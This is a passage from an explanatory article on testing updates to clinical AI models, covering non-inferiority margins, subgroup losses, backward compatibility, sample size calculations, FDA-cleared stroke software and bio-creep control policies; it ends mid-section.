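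The same margin also allows a larger relative increase in missed patients when the model is more sensitive. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues used a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. A loss of that size raises the share of missed patients from 20% to 25% for a model with 80% sensitivity, but from 2% to 7%, more than triple, for a model with 98% sensitivity. Feng and colleagues suggest that the margin could depend on the version used for comparison, which seems sensible.

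In drug trials, researchers often set the margin so that a new drug must keep a good part of the old drug's advantage over a placebo. This approach is harder to apply to a stroke alert because the alert's main benefit is time. Suppose each correct alert saves 30 minutes (an invented figure). A three-point loss of sensitivity then adds an average delay of 0.9 minutes per stroke patient. An update that also delivers every remaining alert two minutes sooner would more than offset this average delay, but three in every 100 stroke patients would each lose half an hour.

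A maker has reason to want a wide margin because it can then release more updates. Some of those updates may be worth a small loss, such as when the new version is cheaper or works without a measurement that many hospitals can't take. But Feng and colleagues warn that companies have also changed medical products for purely financial reasons, such as to sell a supposedly improved version or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products.

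Patients don't all want the same margin either. Someone having a stroke wants as little loss of sensitivity as possible, while someone without one would rather avoid a false alarm. If the current version can't read images from a hospital's scanner, patients there may accept a wider margin than patients who already benefit from the model. It would therefore help if, before seeing the results, the maker stated how a loss as large as the margin would harm patients and what they would get in return.

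### When a subgroup loses

An update can perform better on average but much worse for some patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a guarantee of better average performance does not apply to every subpopulation or every point in time.

For example, Siddappa and colleagues studied an update that added laboratory results to a model estimating, three hours after a patient's arrival, how likely that patient was to need admission to the hospital. The update raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.802. If staff reviewed the 20% of visits with the highest scores, their list would include 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But about one visit in six had no laboratory results yet. Among the admitted patients in that group, the share on the list fell from 18.8% to 4.2%.

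In a typical test set, this meant that 38 of 889 such patients made the list instead of 167, mainly because the model had learned to treat untested patients as lower risk. They are lower risk on average, and the model's calibration for them improved. But it was no better at telling which of them were sick, so they ranked below patients with test results. A maker that checked only the AUC, the calibration and the total number of admitted patients on the list would have seen all three improve.

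The researchers found nearly the same loss at a second hospital. They could fix most of it by reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as they had after ordinary retraining. At the first hospital, this brought the group's figure back to 18.7% and lowered the overall figure only from 38.4% to 38.1%. But untested Black patients still did worse than after ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%). Standard checks by age, sex or race would have shown the loss only as part of an average, because the update had created the group that did worse.

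Updates can also affect familiar groups unevenly. Davis and colleagues found that updates aimed at the whole population sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes left them unchanged. Their updates to a pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the surgical cases, than for women.

An update can narrow the gap between groups by making the model worse for the group that was doing better, so requiring that the gap not widen is not enough. Gaps are also hard to measure, as Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. Suppose the old version has 50% sensitivity in both groups, so the true gap is zero. In a finite sample the two figures will differ a little by chance, and because the size of a gap can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out, and the old gap is overestimated on average. In one of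 their examples, an update opens a true gap of five points, but the measured increase would average only about three. Averaging over more reporting periods makes the estimate less variable but doesn't remove the bias.

Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten reporting periods of 1,250 cases. Each audit tested whether the gap in sensitivity had changed by more than half a point. With one common type of confidence interval, 78 audits gave a correct conclusion, three gave a wrong one, and the rest were inconclusive. A different type of interval, calculated from the same data, gave 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, so a larger share of its conclusions were wrong. Of those 43, 13 wrongly indicated that the gap had shrunk.

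A simpler approach is to test the update for non-inferiority in each group separately, which would reveal a group for which the model has become worse. But good updates will fail more often. With six groups and two measures there are 12 tests, and if a good update has a 90% chance of passing each one independently, it has only a 28% chance of passing them all. Small groups make this worse because their confidence intervals are wide. A maker will probably have to choose in advance a few groups that must pass, including any group that lacks the data an update adds, and report results for the others without requiring them to pass.

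### New errors where the old version was right

Suppose the old stroke model caught 90 of 100 strokes and the new one catches 92 of them. The new model may catch the same 90 plus two more, or it may catch all ten that the old model missed but miss eight that the old model caught. Its sensitivity is 92% either way. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flips" for cases like those eight, which the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

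These errors matter because clinicians learn when to trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model that predicts readmission with 95% accuracy. Over a year, she learns that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

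They measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. The updated stroke model missed eight of the 90 confirmed strokes that the old model caught, so its score among confirmed positives is 82 out of 90, or 91%. In the readmission example, the score can't be lower than about 98%, even if every new error affects an elderly patient. A high score can therefore hide a serious problem in one group.

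Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on people with an online game. Paid participants decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They could accept its answer or work out the correct one at a cost. A wrong decision lost them four times what a correct acceptance earned. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Participants did better than with the old AI when the update introduced no new kinds of errors, but worse when it did, because they had to relearn when to trust it. This is decent evidence that compatibility can matter. However, the participants had no expertise in the task, whereas a neurologist can look at the scan and may notice a bad answer sooner.

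Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't tell how or why an update changed a model. He notes that users' performance with a model eventually recovers as they adjust to the new version, but patients could be at risk in the meantime. Some users may be slow to adjust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

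Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict death in the hospital on 200 cases, then trained new ones on 5,000. For one type of model, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. Training the original on 200 cases is an extreme example, so most updates of a marketed device should score higher. Bansal and colleagues also showed that developers could improve compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, often with little loss of performance while the penalty was small.

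The compatibility score depends on the alert threshold, which is awkward for models that rank patients. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore look at pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. Their score is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. If the new model's AUC is at least as high as the old one's, the score has a minimum:

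(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

If an update raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, the minimum is about 0.81, so a score of 0.85 would be less impressive than it sounds.

In tests on intensive care records, a penalty for lost pairs raised the average score from 0.947 to 0.966. The AUC fell by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so the more compatible model would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.02. Ötles and colleagues did no user study, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what counts as a good score.

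More recent work by Siddappa and colleagues shows other limits. An update that copies the old model has perfect compatibility but corrects nothing, so they also report the share of old errors that an update fixes. When they applied the penalty to their laboratory update, the share of admitted, untested patients on the list rose only to 11.3%, well below the 18.8% after ordinary retraining. The penalty protects correctly ranked pairs, but it doesn't guarantee that a patient keeps their place on a list.

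Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, repeatedly retrained models that predict dangerously high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. Up to 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Predictions were less stable for girls, older children and children from poorer families, and the AUC did not always reveal this. The models were weak, with average AUCs of about 0.65 at best, and the 7% includes changes that corrected an error. Even so, families have reason to doubt the warnings if they change after each update.

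A maker also can't assume that new errors will appear only in difficult cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of openly available language models. It found that the old model's difficulty with a case or low confidence did not fully explain the negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version got wrong. A stroke detector is a very different kind of model, but retesting only the scans that were hard for the old version would be risky.

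A maker that runs both versions on the same cases already has the most useful information, the list of strokes that the old version caught and the new one missed. Specialists could check whether those patients have something in common, such as age, scanner type or clot location. If they do, the maker could fix the problem before release or describe it in the notice to users, since a neurologist can act on a warning that the new version misses more clots in elderly patients but not on a message that overall accuracy has improved.

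## How many cases one update needs

The number of cases the test needs also depends on how often the two versions disagree on strokes. Only strokes that one version catches and the other misses can show whether the update is better or worse, because the rest add nothing to the difference in sensitivity. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), old and new models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases under realistic updates, so a maker has to collect data from many patients to find the few on whom the versions disagree.

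### From disagreements to a number of cases

Both versions classify the same n confirmed positive cases. Let b be the number that only the new version detects and c the number that only the old version detects. The estimated change in sensitivity is (b − c)/n.

Each patient contributes +1, −1 or 0 to this difference. If the versions are equally sensitive, the variance of one patient's contribution equals ψ (psi), the share of confirmed positives on which the versions disagree. The standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is √(ψ/n).

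To pass with a margin of ε, an update needs a confidence interval for the change in performance whose lower end is above −ε. That lower end is z_α standard errors below the estimate, where α is the chance of passing an update whose performance has dropped by exactly ε. For a one-sided α of 2.5%, z_α is 1.96.

The maker also wants a good update to pass, and the chance that it does is called the power of the test. If the versions are truly equal, the estimate will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below zero in 80% of tests, so z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. The margin has to leave room for both allowances:

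ε = (z_α + z_β) × √(ψ/n)

Solving for n gives the number of confirmed positives:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × ψ / ε²

Suppose both versions of the stroke model have a true sensitivity of 90% and disagree on 8% of confirmed positives. The squared term is about 7.85. With a five-point margin, n = 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.05², which rounds up to 252 confirmed positives.

The versions would disagree on only about 20 of those 252 patients. If the new version catches nine strokes that the old one missed and misses 11 that the old one caught, it passes. If those counts are eight and 12, it narrowly fails, so one patient can decide the result.

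Because the margin is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of confirmed positives needed. A two-point margin needs about 1,570, and a one-point margin needs about 6,280.

The test also needs more cases if the two versions run on different patients, for example the old one at some hospitals and the new one at others. The variances of the two sensitivities then add, so 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 replaces ψ. With a five-point margin, each version needs about 566 confirmed positives, for a total of 1,132, or four and a half times as many as in the paired test.

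### Patients and months

A prospective test includes everyone who is scanned, so the number of patients it needs depends on the prevalence (the share of patients with the condition). In the stroke example, 10% of patients had a blocked artery, so 252 positives would take 2,520 patients. At a prevalence of 2%, the same number of positives would take 12,600.

The table shows how long this would take at a small hospital that scans 500 eligible patients a month and at a large network that scans 10,000 (both monthly volumes are invented).

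| Test | Confirmed positives | Patients at 2% prevalence | Small hospital | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, 5-point margin | 252 | 12,600 | 25 months | 1.3 months |
| Paired, 3-point margin | 698 | 34,900 | 70 months | 3.5 months |
| Paired, 2-point margin | 1,570 | 78,500 | 157 months | 7.9 months |
| Unpaired, 5-point margin | 1,132 | 56,600 | 113 months | 5.7 months |

A small hospital can't verify an update by itself, and even a large network may struggle if the condition is uncommon. A network that treats 500 people with blocked arteries a year would need six months for a five-point margin, about 17 months for a three-point margin, and more than three years for a two-point margin. If the maker retrains the model every year, the next version would be ready before the three-point test finished.

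Researchers do plan studies of this size. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, the protocol for a trial of AI that detects bulging arteries in the brain, calls for 694 patients with an aneurysm. The researchers expect 12% of patients to have one, so they plan to include 5,784 people. The trial is designed to detect a gain in sensitivity from 65% to 75%, which is much larger than most updates are likely to produce.

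Someone also has to establish the correct answer for each scan. If three specialists read each of 12,600 scans, they do 37,800 readings. Makers can reduce this work, for instance by concentrating on scans where the versions disagree, but they still have to wait for enough patients to be scanned.

### Where the simple formula can mislead

The share of disagreements is the hardest input to guess, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits for it. The lower limit is the true difference in sensitivity, and the upper limit is the share expected if the two versions made unrelated mistakes. For two versions with 90% sensitivity, the upper limit is 18%, and the paired test would then need 566 positives instead of 252.

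A retrained model usually repeats many of its predecessor's mistakes, so the two should disagree on a smaller share of positives. If they disagree on 4%, the test needs only 126 positives. This is another reason to train updates to keep the old version's correct answers, because those updates also take fewer cases to verify.

Replacing a supplier's model with a different one could have the opposite effect. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compared two language models on 30 intensive care cases, and exactly one model was right in 11 of them (37%). At that rate, a five-point margin would require about 1,150 cases. But 30 cases are too few to estimate the share well, and it could easily be anywhere from 22% to 54%.

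A maker can deal with this by counting disagreements partway through the test and adjusting the total number of cases. If the rule is fixed in advance and nobody looks at which version is performing better, the maker can't use the adjustment to favor the update.

The calculation also assumes that the two versions are equally good. For the same power, the five-point test needs about 392 positives if the new version is actually one point worse, but only about 175 if it is one point better. A maker that expects an improvement can therefore plan a smaller test, but the update is then less likely to pass if there is no improvement.

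Even with the right inputs, the simple formula tends to underestimate how many cases are needed. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* describes a paired trial with a five-point margin, 10% disagreement, 2.5% one-sided error and 80% power. The simple formula gives 314 patients, but the researchers calculated 350.

The reason seems to be how the standard error is estimated. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) uses a test that estimates it as if the new method were worse by the full margin. A loss of that size requires some disagreements between the two methods, which makes the standard error larger. Planning for this kind of test reproduces the figure of 350 and raises the stroke example from 252 to about 295. At a two-point margin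 the increase is small, from 1,570 to about 1,625.

The bell curve behind the formula is also a poor approximation when samples are very small. Shan and colleagues calculated how often a new diagnostic test would pass if it were exactly at the five-point margin on both sensitivity and specificity. This error rate was meant to be 5%, but it was 12.9% with 20 patients in each group and 8.2% with 50. Exact methods, which add up the probabilities of all possible results, kept it below 5%.

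However, makers should not copy the way Shan and colleagues combine the two measures. They let the error rates for sensitivity and specificity multiply to 5%, which allows about 22% for each. A new version that had lost five points of sensitivity but greatly improved its specificity could then pass about 22% of the time. In one of their examples, a scan passes an exact test of non-inferiority on both measures with a margin of one point, although only 11 patients had the disease. Requiring each measure to pass separately at 2.5% is much safer. This takes few extra cases when most patients don't have the condition, because there are already plenty for testing specificity.

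Finally, the formula only works if the maker has settled on one update before looking at the test cases. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined the practice of trying several candidates, choosing the best and accepting it if it scores higher than the current model on the same data. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on fresh data. That share was 38% to 64% when the measured gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% when the gain was more than two points.

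Sunaryono's alternative is to choose the update on one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the lower confidence limit of the gain exceeds a margin. In 12 clinical tasks, this cut the share of false improvements from 20% to zero. The tasks came from only six sources, so the result may not hold everywhere, but the general finding is consistent with the formula. At 8% disagreement, a developer needs about 6,270 confirmed positives for an 80% chance of proving a true gain of one point, and few have that many.

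### Subgroups, hospitals and imperfect answers

If an update has to pass separately in a subgroup, that subgroup needs its own 252 confirmed positives. A group that makes up a tenth of the positives reaches that number only when the whole test has 2,520 positives. At 2% prevalence, the test would need about 126,000 patients.

Actual tests use far fewer cases than this. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Rapid Vessel Occlusion, a stroke alert from the company iSchemaView, together with a PCCP that allows retraining (FDA, 2026). The company had tested the software on 282 scans, 113 of them positive. Only three of the positive scans came from Toshiba scanners, and the software detected two, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity on these scanners runs from 21% to 94%.

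Under the plan, each retrained version must be non-inferior to the original results, which serve as the baseline, in every subgroup, including each scanner manufacturer. In a subgroup with three patients, this requirement means very little, since one more miss would lower sensitivity by 33 points. The maker will also test retrained versions on new cases, so the subgroups may grow, but the public summary gives no minimum size. The age groups also differ, since the baseline divides patients at 40 and 60, while the plan divides them at 65.

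Patients from the same hospital are also less informative than the same number of unrelated patients, because they share scanners, staff and local habits. Pairing removes part of the problem, as a hospital with blurry scans makes the task harder for both versions. But an update may still gain at some hospitals and lose at others. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

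Here m is the number of confirmed positives per hospital and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results at the same hospital. With 25 positives per hospital and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.48. Instead of 252 positives, the maker would then need about 373, from 15 hospitals.

If only ten hospitals take part, the maker needs about 500 positives, because each additional patient from the same hospital adds less information. Four hospitals would never be enough, since at this correlation they can provide at most the equivalent of 200 independent positives, however many patients they scan. Nam (2011), in *Power and sample size requirements for non-inferiority*, likewise found that the number of patients in each cluster has only a secondary effect on power. Adding hospitals is therefore usually better than collecting data for longer at the same ones.

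Cases read by the same radiologists can be correlated, just as cases from the same hospital can. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used a five-point margin, corrected for this because the same pairs of radiologists had read many of the scans.

Mistakes in the reference standard can be more dangerous, because they may make a bad update look acceptable. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a blocked artery, and the panel finds all of them but also wrongly labels 98 (1%) of the other 9,800 as positive. About a third of the 298 patients labeled positive would then have no blocked artery.

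If both versions treat those 98 scans alike, a true loss of five points appears as only 3.4. To keep the same protection, the maker would have to lower the margin to 3.4 points and collect about 375 labeled positives. Collecting more cases without changing the margin would only give a more precise estimate of the understated loss.

Even the definition of a positive case can greatly change the measured sensitivity. For Rapid Vessel Occlusion, two out of three neuroradiologists had to agree on each scan, and the main analysis excluded 32 patients with severe narrowing of an artery. Sensitivity was 95.6% without these patients and 86.9% in a secondary analysis that apparently counted them as positives. The maker would therefore have to treat such patients the same way when it tests the next version.

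### Rare failures and the rule of three

The formula breaks down when two versions almost never disagree. As ψ approaches zero, so does n, but ten scans on which the versions agree can't rule out a five-point loss.

When an event has not occurred in n independent cases, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on its true rate at about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

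If the new version catches every stroke that the old one caught in a test with 60 confirmed positives, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/60, so the maker can be 95% confident that the loss of sensitivity is below five points. At the stricter one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the 3 becomes about 3.7 and the maker needs just over 70 positives. A test with 20 or 30 positives is therefore too small for a five-point margin, even if the versions agree on every patient.

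The software Rapid Vessel Occlusion, for example, caught all 70 blocked arteries on scans with slices between 0.625 and 0.8 mm thick. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, but by the rule of three it might still miss up to 4.3% of such cases. The maker's own confidence interval gives a maximum miss rate of 5.2%, mainly because the interval is two-sided.

The rule comes up often in drug safety research. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 cases, so they also recruited a comparison group of patients who received other treatment. Without it, they could not have told how many of the cases the drug had caused.

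*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works within subgroups, but warns that it can make an unobserved harm seem more common than it is. The result is an upper limit and should not be used as an estimate.

By this rule, a test of normal size is too small to rule out rare failures in an update. To show that a new version crashes without sending an alert in fewer than one in 1,000 scans, the maker needs 3,000 scans with no such crash. If one scan crashes, the maker needs about 4,750. If the failure affects only patients with a blocked artery, all 3,000 cases must be confirmed positives, which requires 150,000 patients at 2% prevalence. No maker is likely to collect that many before each release, so hospitals will probably discover some rare failures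 in use.

### Calibration and individual risks

A paired test of sensitivity can't check calibration. If an update halves every score and the maker also halves the threshold, both versions raise the same alerts, but a patient whose real risk is 80% now scores 0.4. Calibration therefore needs a separate test with its own sample size.

The statistician Richard Riley and his colleagues have developed widely used methods for this. They apply to external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on new patients. Rather than ask whether a model passes, the researchers decide how precisely they want to measure its performance. They do this for several measures and use the largest sample size that results:

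- The observed/expected ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. It should be close to 1.
- The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme or too cautious.
- The C-statistic is the same as the AUC when the outcome is yes or no.
- Net benefit weighs correct alerts against false ones at a particular threshold.

For the observed/expected ratio, the required number of patients is approximately

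n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ (phi) is the prevalence and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. If the confidence interval is to run from about 0.9 to 1.1, SE must be 0.051.

*P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, used Riley's approach to plan the validation of a future model. The validation would need 1,538 patients for an outcome that affects 20% of them. For death, which affects 2%, it would need 18,839 patients, of whom about 377 would die. Checking calibration at this precision therefore takes somewhat more patients with the outcome than the five-point test of sensitivity, which needs 252.

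*External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* uses an interval half as wide for the same ratio. At 2% prevalence, that would raise the number of patients needed to about 75,000.

These methods work for any kind of AI model. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* reviews Riley's formulas and explains that the model's complexity doesn't matter, because a validation study treats its predictions as fixed. It also proposes a Bayesian version that allows for uncertainty about how well the model will perform. The calculations are not hard to do, and Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, point to free software for them called pmvalsampsize. Yet they report that the datasets used to train and test predictive AI are often too small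 and that researchers rarely justify the sample size.

Good calibration is only weak evidence that one patient's risk estimate is accurate. Patients who score 0.2 may have a 20% risk on average even if some should have scored 0.1 and others 0.3. Many of these patients would have received different scores if the model had been trained on a different sample of the same size. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) addresses this uncertainty in individual estimates.

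The stability of those estimates depends mostly on the training data, so a larger test set doesn't make them more stable. A maker that retrains a model should therefore calculate separately how much data it needs for training and for testing. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites a series of papers by Riley, Whittle and colleagues on how much data is needed to develop or update "fair and precise" models. The amount of data affects fairness because estimates are usually least certain for groups with few patients in the training data. For neural networks, though, Collins and colleagues note that no established formula exists for the size of the training set. Developers have to rely on simulations or keep adding data until performance stops improving.

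### The test sets that makers report

Most public summaries of cleared devices don't say how many patients were in the test. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found a reported sample size for only 47%. The median was 300, the middle half were between 135 and 700, and the full range was 5 to 374,160. The abstract describes these as training samples but the results section doesn't, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the tests.

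If half of 300 patients were positive, a paired test could support a margin of about 6.5 points at 8% disagreement. If 2% were positive, there would be only six confirmed positives and the test would be nearly useless. The median number of hospitals was four, too few for the five-point test in the clustering example.

Software that looks for strokes and brain hemorrhages allows a closer comparison. The table combines the figures for Rapid Vessel Occlusion with those from four short digests of FDA documents published by Innolitics, a consultancy: *Methinks CTA Stroke*, *StrokeSENS LVO*, *Hyper Insight* and *Scaida BrainCT-ICH (v1.0)*. The last column shows the smallest margin that a paired test of an update could support with the same number of positives, assuming 8% disagreement and 80% power.

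| Device | Cases | Confirmed positives | Smallest margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Vessel Occlusion | 282 | 113 | 7.5 |
| Methinks CTA Stroke | 336 | 110 | 7.6 |
| StrokeSENS LVO | 400 | 217 | 5.4 |
| Hyper Insight ICH | 394 | 198 | 5.6 |
| Scaida BrainCT-ICH | 294 | 188 | 5.8 |

None of these test sets is large enough for a five-point margin, let alone a two-point one. Positives make up between a third and nearly two-thirds of the cases. Makers can assemble that mix from archives, but a hospital would normally see a far smaller share of positives among new patients.

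The test sets are this size because the makers only had to show that one version was good enough. For this type of software, that typically means the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity must exceed 80%. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% needs only about 108 confirmed positives for an 80% chance of meeting the sensitivity standard. Some makers use more cases. Siemens tested its stroke detector on 602 patients from four sites, according to Innolitics (2025), and Harrison.ai used 977 consecutive scans in the first test group for its software that detects damaged brain tissue, according to Innolitics (2026).

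A standard designed for the first version can be too lenient for an update. The plan for Rapid Vessel Occlusion requires retrained versions to keep the lower confidence limits for overall sensitivity and specificity at 80% or above. The original caught 108 of 113 blocked arteries. On a test set of the same size, a new version could catch as few as 99 and still meet the sensitivity requirement, even though its sensitivity would be eight percentage points lower. The maker's only protection against such a loss is the non-inferiority test in each subgroup, and the public summary doesn't disclose the margins.

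Other plans give even less detail. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which measures bleeding in the brain, with a plan that allows both retraining and new thresholds. The summary states that updates will be held to the same rigor as the original device, but gives no number of cases for either. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA asked the public for advice on endpoints and sample sizes in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices.

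## A long series of updates

Suppose a maker releases 20 updates over several years and tests each one properly. An update whose loss equals the non-inferiority margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. If all 20 updates are that bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

The maker can fix this with stricter tests. If each test has an error rate of 0.125%, the total for 20 updates is at most 2.5%. In the stroke example, with a five-point margin and 8% disagreement, each test then needs about 480 confirmed positives instead of 252.

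Stricter tests don't solve the other problem, because the margin still allows a loss at every update. If the maker compares each update only with the version before it, five successive losses of five points would take sensitivity from 90% to 65%. Five losses of that size would almost never all pass, but smaller ones could. With 252 confirmed positives, an update that loses three points has about a 20% chance of passing. With 1,570, it has about an 80% chance, because a larger test can more reliably show that the loss is under five points. At that larger size, five such updates would all pass about a third of the time and lower sensitivity by 15 points in total. Collecting more cases therefore makes bio-creep more likely, unless the maker also narrows the margin or changes which version each update is compared with.

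The FDA's advice to compare an update with both the original and the latest version limits the total loss, but it doesn't protect improvements made since the original. Suppose the original had 80% sensitivity and later versions reached 95%. Updates could then lower sensitivity by three points at a time until it was back at 80%, and each would be within five points of the version before it and no worse than the original.

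### Approval policies

Feng and colleagues framed this problem in their 2019 study of bio-creep, soon after the FDA first proposed change protocols without saying how to design one. They treat a protocol as an automatic approval policy. At regular intervals, the maker proposes a new version, and data arrive from a new batch of patients with known diagnoses. The policy compares the candidates with earlier versions on these patients and approves the latest candidate that passes. A candidate that hasn't passed within a set waiting time is no longer considered.

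Statisticians call this online hypothesis testing. The tests come one at a time, nobody knows how many there will be, and the maker can use each result to design the next update. In the study, the maker can propose any update, including a harmful one, and updates are judged only on performance. As before, an acceptable update must be non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one.

Each candidate can simply be tested against the first version or against the current one, but neither policy limits the errors over a whole series. Feng and colleagues therefore define error rates for the series as a whole. One is the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time points. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved before it, so a slow decline counts as an error even if every step was small.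 The count is also an upper limit on the chance of making any bad approval in the window.

Their policy for controlling this count combines three techniques:

- **Gate-keeping** sets the order of the comparisons. The candidate faces the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at its first failure. Each comparison can use the full error allowance, because a bad candidate can't get through without passing against the first version that it should have failed against.
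- **Group-sequential tests** let the maker check a candidate several times as patients accumulate. The maker divides the candidate's error allowance among these checks in advance.
- **Alpha-investing** works like a budget (alpha is the usual symbol for an error rate). Each candidate's tests use up part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the tests leave the window.

With a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points, each candidate gets an error allowance of a little over 1%. If the window never ends, nothing returns to the budget and the allowance shrinks for later candidates, which statisticians call alpha-death. A maker could, for example, allow the kth update an error of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the total never exceeds α. With α set to 2.5%, the 20th update of the stroke model would need about 700 confirmed positives.

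A policy this strict may reject useful updates, so Feng and colleagues offer a second standard that tolerates more errors if the model keeps improving. They call an approved version a benchmark if it has proved superior to the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

where both counts cover the same window. A similar ratio limits the number of false benchmarks. (The policy actually controls a close relative of each ratio, the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator.) At a limit of 0.2, a maker with no new benchmarks may make 0.2 bad approvals on average, and one with four new benchmarks may make one. The formula counts benchmarks because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

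### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues tested these policies on simulated models, with five-point margins. The two simple policies used an error rate of 5% per test, and the two controlled policies used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15. They ran each scenario 50 times.

In the first scenario, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. In the second, proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately declined and improved. In the third, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on more data. The table gives sensitivity. Specificity was similar, except that the never-updated model's was higher in the third scenario.

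| Policy | Slow decline, final | Rise and fall, final | More training data, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Close to guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the bad approval ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

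Comparing only with the current version led to bio-creep in the first scenario, where the policy approved about nine updates and the model lost seven points on each measure. Comparing only with the first version failed in the second scenario, where the policy approved 42 updates on average and the model lost much of what it had gained. The controlled policies avoided both problems but took longer to approve updates. In the third scenario, they were slightly slower than the simple tests and much slower than approving everything. In a fourth scenario, where each proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity was about 75% with the controlled policies and 77% with comparisons against the current version.

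These results are encouraging, but a budget of 0.2 is high for a stroke alert. The policies also used a lot of data. The second scenario took 20,000 patients with known diagnoses over 100 time points, and the first took 239,000.

The guarantees hold only if each test controls its own error rate. Feng and colleagues ensure this by testing only on prospectively collected monitoring data, which can't have influenced the update. The new patients must also represent those the model will serve, and someone must know their true diagnoses.

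The guarantees also assume that the population stays constant. If conditions change but the ranking of the versions doesn't, the maker can still control errors by testing each period separately and combining the results. If the ranking keeps changing, an error is hard to define, since an approval that looks bad this month may look good next month. In one simulation of this kind, each proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended at 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% for a model that was never updated.

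In their 2022 paper on quality improvement for clinical AI, Feng and colleagues consider online hypothesis testing the strongest available way to approve a developer's updates, though under the same assumption that the patient population doesn't change. The 2019 study suggests that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between, rather than leaving such a policy to run forever.

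### When the patients change too

If patients change between updates, a maker that tests each version only on its own new test set can't tell what caused a change in the results. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measures to separate the causes. All five authors work at the FDA. They write S(M|D) for the performance of model M on dataset D, with V for the new version and its dataset and V − 1 for the previous ones:

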